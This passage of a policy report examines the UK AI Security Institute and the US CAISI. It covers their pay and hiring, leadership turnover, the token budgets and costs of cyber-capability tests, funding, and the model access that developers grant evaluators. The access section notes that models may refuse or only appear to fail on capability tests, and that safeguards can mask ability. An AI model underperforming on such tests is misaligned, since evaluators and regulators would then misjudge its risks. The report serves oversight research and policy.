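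The same brief puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000 and compares this with federal salaries. The figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay, and its totals normally include shares and bonuses as well as salary. The gap in cash pay is therefore smaller than this comparison implies.

| Post | Yearly pay | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
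| Delivery manager, British government AI directorate | £54,415–£64,995 | Salary |
| AISI technical staff | £65,000–£145,000 | Salary and technical allowance |
| Cabinet Office AI innovation director | Up to £163,000 | Salary |
| US General Schedule maximum, 2025 | $195,200 | Salary |
| Usual US maximum with extras, 2025 | $250,600 | Salary, bonuses and awards |
| Median software engineer at AI companies | Over $500,000 | Normally salary, bonuses and shares |

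No government pay scale can match the shares that AI companies offer. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Without dilution from new share issues, shares worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation would be worth about $22 million at the later one. An evaluator who turned down such an offer in 2023 gave up far more than the difference in salary, but could not have known then how much the shares would rise.

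### How AISI recruited people anyway

AISI obtained two exceptions to normal civil service practice. The first was the technical allowance. According to its 2026 advert, the post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff because it requires deep expertise in frontier AI. The second was an exemption from the requirement to fill posts through fair and open competition.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the exemption came about. In 2024, AISI approached the commission, which regulates civil service hiring. Candidates in the field expected to start work about a week after applying, and AISI's parent department argued that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the commission exempt appointments when the needs of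 the civil service justify it. Departments normally have to ask about each senior appointment separately, but for AISI the commission piloted "class approvals", which let the institute make a small number of appointments within agreed conditions before it had identified the people.

The conditions covered the type of role and AISI's selection process, which included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report its appointments regularly, and the commission publishes the senior ones. After monitoring the pilot, the commission raised the number of exemptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

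Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. Their evidence is an account by the commission, which has an interest in presenting its own scheme as a success. AISI's published tests are better evidence that the hiring worked, because people without the right skills could not have built them.

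The exemption removed a delay, but AISI still hires more slowly than a company. The 2026 advert lists an application, a take-home test and four interviews or conversations. Candidates then need security clearance, for which they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality, and Davies is American, but the residence rule probably still discourages some specialists in California.

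Recruits also get more than money. AISI's advert offers access to unreleased models, ample computing power, freedom from product deadlines and opportunities to publish. According to The Star, many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages for what some of them call a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to stay only for a while.

### How long do they stay?

All 15 senior-paid hires on the commission's list had temporary appointments, each approved for 24 months. These appointments will end between roughly April and October 2027 unless AISI has extended or replaced them. DSIT, AISI's parent department, said in its *Response* to questions about its use of exemptions that its work involves significant numbers of secondees and fixed-term technical staff.

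Lord Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told peers that 12 months is equivalent to three generations of frontier models, Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. By that measure, a recruit who stays two years would see about six generations. But two years is short for a legal rule. A developer might contest a result a year after the test, when the person who chose the settings could already have left, so the evaluators would have to keep records good enough for a successor to defend the result.

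Little information about departures is public. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior AI risk adviser at AISI, now works for a US non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. DSIT's register of senior officials' new jobs shows that two people left the department for Anthropic in 2025, but it does not link either to AISI. These cases are too few to give a turnover rate. Fixed-term contracts set only the expected length of service, since people can leave early.

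AISI's leadership changed in 2026 as well. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was still interim director in May. By September Henry de Zoete was director, according to a letter to him from the chair of a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). By the end of November he shared the role with Burnikell; *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) lists both as directors.

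Jade Leung, who helped establish AISI, stepped back as its full-time chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Over the same months, Burnham's new government was breaking up DSIT, and Tarassenko asked for assurances that AISI would keep its momentum. The institute lost some leadership continuity, but it kept Leung's advice and continued publishing.

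### CAISI's three heads in 2026

CAISI has had more trouble with staffing. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when NIST also had no permanent director, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead it.

Burns was out within days, and accounts of the reason differ. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's account that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department selected someone else.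 If the Post was right, the White House rejected him for the kind of experience the job requires.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). A Commerce Department spokesperson told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that NIST director Arvind Raman would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman still held both jobs in early November, when ABC News reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had "experienced departures".

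A team can run a test without a permanent director, and CAISI finished its joint assessment of Kimi K3 in the same week that Fall's resignation became public. But when test results trigger legal duties, engineers cannot make every decision alone, such as whether to delay a result after a test goes wrong or defend it when a company objects. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time for these decisions, and an acting head whom the White House could replace within days would find it harder to make unwelcome ones.

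### Is federal pay the real obstacle?

The pay figures do not support the claim that hiring and keeping these people is structurally impossible. AISI built a technical staff of more than 100 under a £145,000 pay limit. The Star converts that limit to about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the US General Schedule in 2025. With ordinary bonuses, an American agency could pay its best people about a quarter more.

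The US government also has ways around slow hiring. The personnel office has approved direct hiring for technical AI roles through 2028, which lets agencies skip most of the normal procedure. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and non-profits, or bring in outside experts for up to 130 days a year. The America First Policy Institute lists these powers, and most of its proposals would extend or fund existing powers. Its evidence is stronger on CAISI's weak legal standing and small budget. CAISI has $10 million a year, and paying 20 people the usual maximum of $250,600 would take about half of it.

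CAISI has recruited well despite this. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people believe the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Kelly made a similar claim when she left as director, though directors can be expected to praise their own teams.

AISI's record shows that a government can assemble one good team, but testing every new model by a legal deadline would take more people. They could be harder to find and may care more about pay, since AISI may have started with those most willing to give up money for public service. The same salary may also be harder to accept in the United States, where the leading AI companies have their headquarters and specialists may have better offers nearby.

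Even so, the contrast between AISI and CAISI suggests that recruitment depends on more than salary. The institute's own brief observes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission and working environment. AISI can offer them published work, early access to models and close contact with ministers. In June, CAISI lost much of its ability to publish. It has also had three heads in a year, and a well-regarded researcher was dismissed almost on arrival. A candidate willing to take a large pay cut might reasonably refuse to work under those conditions. Congress or the White House could fix them without raising salaries.

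### Staff from the companies they test

Hiring from AI companies brings in skilled people and conflicts of interest. Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team, and AISI's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. A former employee may be too lenient with an old employer or may hold a grudge against it, and either bias would matter if the test score triggered a legal duty. Developers could also object to a test built by someone who used to work for a competitor.

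Selling shares removes the most obvious financial conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. American rules can require recruits to sell most of their holdings in technology companies. These rules protect the test's credibility but increase what recruits must give up financially to take the job, especially those with the most recent experience at a successful company. Selling shares doesn't remove conflicts that arise from friendships or the hope of a future job offer.

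That hope may be the harder problem, since people on two-year appointments have to think about their next employer while still testing its models. The DSIT register lists the conditions the department places on senior leavers. A deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic less than three weeks after leaving in February 2025. She could not deal with the government for three months and faced limits on lobbying for the company for a year, with exceptions for work under its existing agreement with the government. The department's head of AI engineering joined Anthropic as a member of technical staff on 2 December 2025, the day after he left. His conditions barred him from using privileged information but included no waiting period.

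Most of these restrictions deal with lobbying and commercial advantage, but a departing evaluator would also know the private test tasks, the methods that worked on rival companies' models and the weaknesses in the scoring. A ban on using privileged information formally covers this knowledge, but nobody can easily check whether it has influenced how a company trains its next model. Replacing the exposed tasks would be safer, but would take up the time of the same scarce specialists.

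Keeping evaluators away from tests of their former employers would reduce the bias, provided enough colleagues remained to do the work. In a team of three or four elicitation engineers, two of them from the same company, it could remove half the people able to show what that company's model can do. A complete ban on hiring from the industry would do more harm, since it would have excluded Christiano, Leung and AISI's chief scientist.

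## What does a thorough test cost, and can the evaluators afford it?

An AI agent reads and writes tokens, fragments of text usually shorter than a word. At each step it rereads the history of its attempt, chooses an action, such as scanning a network, and adds the result to the history. If the history is about 100,000 tokens long, each step uses about that many, so a budget of 50 million tokens allows roughly 500 steps and a budget of 2.5 million allows only 25. An agent that needs 40 steps to find the flaw fails under the smaller budget and gets the same score as an agent that could never find it.

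### The March study

Until late 2025, letting a model run longer rarely changed its result on a hacking test, because most models lost track of long tasks or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that this had changed. AISI and the AI security company Irregular each ran part of their private hacking tests with unusually high limits, on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and let the models condense older parts of their history. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action and response.

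The recent models succeeded more often, and solved some tasks for the first time, when given token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points:

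score = 5 + 5.4 × log₂(budget / 2 million)

| Tokens per attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% |
| 4 million | 10% |
| 8 million | 16% |
| 16 million | 21% |
| 32 million | 27% |
| 50 million | 30% |

If a legal duty applied at 20%, this model would trigger it at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 8 million would report 16%, and the duty would not apply.

AISI's samples in the March study were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. AISI also could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models rather than the software around them. The study covered only hacking, and AISI noted that results from METR, a non-profit evaluator, suggest the gains may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

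### Beyond hacking

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) covered several other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. Models could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the attempts, the models also learned whether each answer was right. The table shows how much the average score rose when the researchers exceeded the budget that published tests normally use.

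| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software tasks) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
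| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models. The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. AISI found that their scores rose by about 25% between one million and ten million tokens. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack.

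On the expert questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with feedback on whether answers were right and by 9 points without it. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, so a hacking test can fairly give that feedback. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a virus might need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether they worked, so a biology test that gave this feedback would overstate how much the model could help that person.

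For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues reused earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. They measured how fast each model was still improving when the budget ran out:

remaining growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

AISI measured growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and counted anything below one point as weak. The model in its illustration would still be gaining about 18 points. All ten real models were still gaining more than one point at 50 million tokens, so AISI has yet to find the ceiling of any of them on these tasks. On the 32-step attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

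AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would require evaluators to check that raising a model's budget no longer lets it complete harder tasks. This could suit a legal rule better than a fixed number of tokens, which would soon be too low. But the evaluator could not know beforehand what the test would cost or when it would end, which is awkward if the result is due within 30 days.

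### Two hours or fourteen

A low token budget particularly distorts the time horizon, because agents run out of tokens on long tasks first. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed the 32-step attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens.

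AISI estimated the length of hacking task that leading models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A legal duty for models that can do a full working day's hacking would apply only under the larger token budget.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days at the larger one for models released over the past year. AISI used the smaller budget when it estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. If the leading closed models gain more from extra tokens than open-weight ones do, the gap could be wider for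 a well-funded attacker.

### Pricing a test

Fifty million tokens cost much less than the same number of fresh ones, because most of them are earlier text that the model rereads at each step. Providers store this text and charge much less for it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of what AI agents can build on a limited budget, counts stored input at one-tenth the rate of fresh input and output at double that rate. If 95% of the tokens in an attempt were stored input, 50 million would cost about as much as 7 to 10 million fresh ones. A legal token limit would have to specify how tokens are counted. AISI counts every token equally, but CAISI applied a weighted limit of one million to DeepSeek V4 Pro. That limit could correspond to several million tokens by AISI's count.

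In the March study, AISI paid attention to cost as well as scores. With the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. Take a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each. Its 1,000 attempts could use up to 50 billion tokens, and at AISI's average price they would cost:

100 tasks × 10 attempts × $10 = $10,000

If every attempt cost $60, the total would be $60,000.

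A thorough test would include more than this. An evaluator might repeat it with budgets of 2.5 million and 10 million tokens, although AISI can also get those scores from the longer attempts by noting when the model first succeeded. The evaluator would also test four older models for comparison. It might run all five models 100 times on each of two cyber ranges, with 100 million tokens per attempt, and try ten combinations of prompts and tools on the new model. The estimate below assumes that cost rises in proportion to the token limit.

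| Part of the test | Attempts | At AISI's average cost | At AISI's highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 50 million tokens | 1,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| New model, two smaller budgets | 2,000 | $2,500 | $15,000 |
| Four older models, all three budgets | 12,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Five models on two cyber ranges | 1,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Ten trial set-ups for the new model | 10,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
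| Total | 26,000 | $182,500 | about $1.1 million |

More than half of the money goes on elicitation. The total would be lower if the evaluator tried the set-ups on only a sample of the tasks or reused its results for the older models. It would be higher for a new model with expensive tokens. The estimate covers only hacking and leaves out the cost of the computers that host the simulated networks.

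Costs rise steeply when an evaluator tries to find the limit of what a model can do. In AISI's illustration, raising the score from 30% to 50% would take another 3.7 doublings of the token budget, to about 650 million tokens per attempt, and would raise the cost of the basic test from $10,000 to about $130,000. On Epoch's MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens.

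Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, meaning the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. An attacker with $1,000 who can retry freely could make 100 attempts and, if the attempts were independent, would have a 99% chance of at least one success. A model that scores 5% may therefore be usable as a weapon. A legal threshold set in these terms, for example at $500 per successful attack, would reflect what attackers can afford, but a developer could cross it just by cutting its prices.

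### Stopping early

AISI's free tool optstop, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), saves money by ending a test once further attempts would add little information. After each batch of results, the software calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate. It stops the test when the interval is narrow enough, for instance five percentage points wide at 97% probability, or when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. It applies these rules both to repeated attempts at one task and to a whole group of tasks.

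Rare successes need extra care because a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has still shown that it can do the task. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so testing continues for longer.

Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, most of them with 200 questions and ten attempts at each. It would have cut the number of attempts by between 57% and 97%. On pass-or-fail questions, the kind most like a hacking task, the reduction was between 59% and 84%. Scores on the shortened tests differed from those on the full tests by at most 2.2 points. A similar reduction would lower the cost of the basic $10,000 test to between $1,600 and $4,100.

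Savings may be smaller for hacking tests. Pilditch used public benchmarks of questions and writing tasks, where each attempt is a single answer, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with fewer planned attempts have fewer to cut. Savings were also smaller for middling scores than for very high or very low ones, so a model scoring near a 50% threshold would be among the most expensive to test.

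The second stopping rule is risky in a legal test because an interval can stop narrowing while it is still wide. With 100 tasks ranging evenly from very easy to very hard, the 97% interval for the model's success rate on similar tasks would still be about 12 points wide no matter how many times the model attempted them. The software could reasonably stop there, but a regulator would need more tasks to decide a case near the legal threshold.

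Early stopping also leaves the token limit for each attempt unchanged. It can make a test with a 50-million-token limit affordable by reducing the number of attempts, but it cannot show what a model would have done with 100 million.

### People cost more than tokens

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a technical employee at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The $182,500 test therefore costs about as much as one such employee for six months.

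Writing the tasks is likely to cost more than running them. If a specialist needs a week to build and check a hacking task, 100 tasks would take about two working years and cost $700,000. Distinguishing a model that scores 50% from one that scores 45% requires 1,100 independent tasks. At that rate, writing them would take 22 years of work and cost $7.7 million, while running each once would cost $11,000. Someone must also read the logs, which can run to hundreds of pages, according to IFP.

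An evaluator short of staff can partly compensate by spending more on tokens. AISI's two-week experiment with prompts and tools, which added nearly ten points to one model's score, would have cost about $13,500 at IFP's rate if one engineer did the work. Doubling the basic test's budget to 100 million tokens would cost another $10,000 and, in AISI's illustration, add about five points. But the improved set-up needed far fewer tokens for the same result, so skilled work also makes every later attempt cheaper.

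Government evaluators probably keep token limits low more to save time and keep results comparable than to save money. AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models used 350 attempts per model. At the average March price, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would have increased the cost per model from about $175 to $3,500. Time is the bigger constraint. If an attempt takes eight hours and the provider lets 50 run at once, the basic test takes almost a week, and the ten trial set-ups take more than two months.

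For groups with less money, tokens can be the tighter limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which measured how agents improve with more computing power, gave each of four agents 100 million tokens per task and ran each agent five times on every task. The researchers could afford only fourteen tasks, for a planned total of about 28 billion tokens, a little over half of the maximum for the basic test.

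### £66 million and $10 million

AISI reports funding of £66 million a year, or about $89 million at the rate The Star used to convert AISI's pay limit. The money also has to cover research on safeguards and work with other governments. AISI can draw on more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

CAISI's budget is much smaller and harder to state as one number. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. It also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) shows that the award went to CAISI under its earlier name. IFP spreads the loan over 2025 and 2026 and so estimates CAISI's yearly funding at about $15 million.

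AISI therefore has about nine times as much money as CAISI without the loan, and about six times as much if half the loan is included. The first ratio is the better guide to future funding. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* records that the fund has transferred the full $10 million and that $6.2 million of it is already committed.

CAISI can receive at most $10 million, or 18%, of the $55 million set aside for AI work across NIST in the 2026 spending bill, and the law doesn't guarantee it any of that money. The statement that accompanied the bill, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, sets "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants more money for the centre, gave the same split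 in a letter to Congress. Some reports greatly overstate the centre's funding. Cummings (2026), for example, wrote in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* that it had received the full $55 million, its largest allocation ever.

Funding for 2027 was still undecided in early December 2026. The president had requested $27 million, and the House Appropriations Committee (2026) had recommended up to $15 million, part of it for grants on the security of AI chips. A temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

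Suppose each body ran the full hacking test on ten new models a year. This would cost about $1.8 million at AISI's average price per attempt and $11 million at its highest:

| Budget | Share at the average price | Share at the highest price |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, about $89 million | 2% | 12% |
| CAISI with half the loan, $15 million | 12% | 73% |
| CAISI's appropriation alone, $10 million | 18% | 110% |

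AISI could afford the tokens for hacking tests even at the highest price, and could test for several other risks too. CAISI could afford the tokens at the average price, but would also need the staff to write and run the tasks. At the highest price, its whole appropriation would not cover the hacking tests alone.

### How much would an adequate CAISI cost?

IFP estimates that a limited CAISI would need $26 million a year and an equipped one $84 million. The limited centre would run basic tests for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. The equipped one could do everything assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, including frequently testing American and foreign models, working with intelligence agencies and taking a leading role in international standards.

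The model starts from the staff needed for each task, at about $350,000 per person. For the equipped centre, this gives $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and monitoring the field, and $13.7 million for outside expertise and work with industry and other countries. IFP then adds managers and support staff, and 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants come to 10% of the resulting base, and computing power to 8%. The total is therefore 1.18 times the base:

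- Limited centre: $26 million / 1.18 = $22 million, with about $1.8 million for computing power
- Equipped centre: $84 million / 1.18 = $71 million, with about $5.7 million for computing power

At the average price, the limited centre's $1.8 million would barely cover ten full hacking tests a year, leaving nothing for tests of biology, chemistry or a model's ability to act on its own. The equipped centre could pay for about 31 such tests, enough for ten models in each of three fields. At the highest price, the limited centre could test one model and the equipped centre five. The 8% assumption is reasonable for an equipped centre at the March average, but it leaves little room for expensive models.

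The share would probably have to rise. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, even with the smaller budget. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and the number of tokens needed for the longest tasks grows by a factor of about 3.5 to 6. If the price per token fell as fast as token use grew, 8% might still be enough. If the price only halved, testing would cost roughly two to three times as much after a year, while staff costs would barely change.

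IFP also assumes that finished tests can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let staff move from writing tests to running them. If advances in models make the tests outdated sooner, the staffing estimate is also too low.

The estimate came from conversations with leading evaluation organisations and a comparison with bodies such as AISI. AISI spends about as much as the equipped centre would, which modestly supports the estimate. IFP's claim that the US would spend $850 million a year if it matched Britain's share of government spending is less useful, because testing a given model costs the same in both countries regardless of the rest of the budget.

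### Who pays for the tokens?

To test a closed model, an evaluator has to send every prompt to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. If the model has been released, the evaluator can buy tokens like any other customer. Pilditch, for example, reached OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' APIs. The developer must supply access to an unreleased model, as Anthropic did when it gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview.

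AISI published its costs per attempt in March but did not say who paid them. Who pays matters little in research, but it would matter once a score could trigger a legal duty. A developer that supplied the tokens for free could limit how many the evaluator used, or how many attempts ran at once, and a smaller budget lowers the score. If the evaluator paid the normal price, the developer could still slow the test down, but it would find it harder to justify refusing to supply tokens.

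AISI's best-known computing resource is little help here. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing power in two public programmes, the AI Research Resource and the exascale supercomputing programme, but that sum is the value of equipment it shares with others. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists the intended users as public researchers, universities and smaller companies, who receive hours on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. One call for projects, the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity*, offered 200,000 and 1,000,000 hours. Users can't spend those hours running a closed model unless its developer hands over the parameters.

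AISI can use the public supercomputers to test open-weight models, running as many attempts as its allocation allows and keeping its test tasks away from the developer. This would also avoid the limits that Moonshot's hosting placed on AISI's tests of Kimi K3 before the weights came out. For an unreleased closed model, the developer still decides how many tokens AISI can use and how quickly.

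## Who decides which models are tested and whether the results are published?

A developer that controls how fast an evaluator can run a test also chooses which version of the model to provide, when to deliver it and how much to reveal about its own results. In 2026 the White House took over some of these choices. It stopped CAISI from publishing its reports, and later asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

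### What a tester can conclude from each kind of access

Evaluators learn least when they test a model through the same public interface that customers use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a released model's safeguards can hide its capabilities. If the model fails a hacking task, for example, it may have lacked the skill or refused to try. Limits on the number of requests can also leave evaluators with too few results to draw firm statistical conclusions.

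Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are two forms of one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5.1 could test how well it finds flaws in source code, because its safeguards allow that. But a low score on AISI's 32-step attack might reflect the safeguards rather than the model's ability.

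An evaluator who tests an early version can find a dangerous ability while the company still has time to delay the release or add safeguards. But the released version may behave differently, as the two versions of Mythos Preview did on AISI's industrial range. A version without safeguards, often called "helpful-only", gives a score closer to the model's maximum ability. An evaluator who has versions with and without safeguards can measure the ability and the strength of the safeguards separately. Visible reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, helps the evaluator tell whether the model couldn't do a task, refused to do it, or only appeared to fail.

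Charnock and colleagues call all of this black-box access, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. Suppose a question has a one-word answer that the model gets right 30% of the time. An evaluator with black-box access could estimate this rate by asking the question 100 times, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could read the 30% directly. Log-probabilities help much less with a hacking attempt that takes hundreds of steps.

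White-box access lets the evaluator examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Retraining matters for security because anyone who stole the model's parameters could also retrain the model. AISI often could not retrain the models covered in its *Trends Report*.

Company records and unreleased internal models also help evaluators learn what a developer's strongest systems are doing inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the non-profit evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including those models' raw reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies were running internally, which a test of released products could not have covered.

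| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What an ordinary customer can get from the model | Whether a failure was an inability or a refusal |
| Early version | Whether a danger exists before release | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
| Version without safeguards | Roughly how capable the model is | How well the safeguards would stop an attacker |
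| Visible reasoning | Why the model failed or refused | Whether the text gives the full reason |
| Model internals and retraining | What a thief could get from the model | How the company uses it |
| Internal models and records | What the strongest systems do inside the company | What the company has not shown the tester |

The EU's code of practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with little supporting information might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access with more information for a large jump in ability. They suggest white-box access and comprehensive information for several cases, including when a release decision depends on the test result. A test that triggers legal duties would often be such a case, so by this standard it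 would need the deepest access, which evaluators seldom get.

Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues expect that temporary accounts, audit trails and secure reading rooms can contain these risks, as they do in other industries. They also reason that the benefits might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weaker, because evaluators have often received only black-box access, which carries the least risk for a company.

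### Agreements without a right of access

CAISI's access rests on agreements that began under President Biden. OpenAI and Anthropic joined first, in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated their terms to match the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the OpenAI and Anthropic deals as updated memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions and do not create enforceable duties.

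On paper, CAISI has good access to models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified facilities, and that evaluators from other agencies can take part. Developers "frequently", but not always, supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. If all of these came after the first agreements, CAISI completed about two a month. That is a respectable pace for such a small team, but CAISI has published too few results for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were.

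Cavanaugh and Camilleri observe that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

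The time a company allows for testing can matter as much as the version it supplies. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under AISI's 2024 plan, less than a week is enough only for light automated tests.

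The table below shows how much of the basic 1,000-attempt hacking test an evaluator can complete in different periods at 150 attempts a day (50 at once, eight hours each). Testing each alternative set-up of prompts and tools takes another 1,000 attempts.

| Time with the model | Attempts possible | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 750 | Three-quarters of the basic test |
| 7 days | 1,050 | The basic test |
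| 30 days | 4,500 | The basic test and three alternative set-ups |
| 74 days | 11,100 | The basic test and ten alternative set-ups |

An evaluator could save time by trying the set-ups on a sample of tasks or on an older model from the same company, but less than a week still leaves almost no time for elicitation or for repeating a run that goes wrong. The 30 days of access in Executive Order 14409 would be a large improvement, but that access is also voluntary.

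### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, offering it only to a group of American organisations, and did not give it to AISI for testing. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times report, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute before a release. In the same week, AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of hacking capability. METR, an American non-profit, had tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, so it had access that an allied government lacked.

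The British government's first response was mild, with the Cabinet Office saying that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described others' fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

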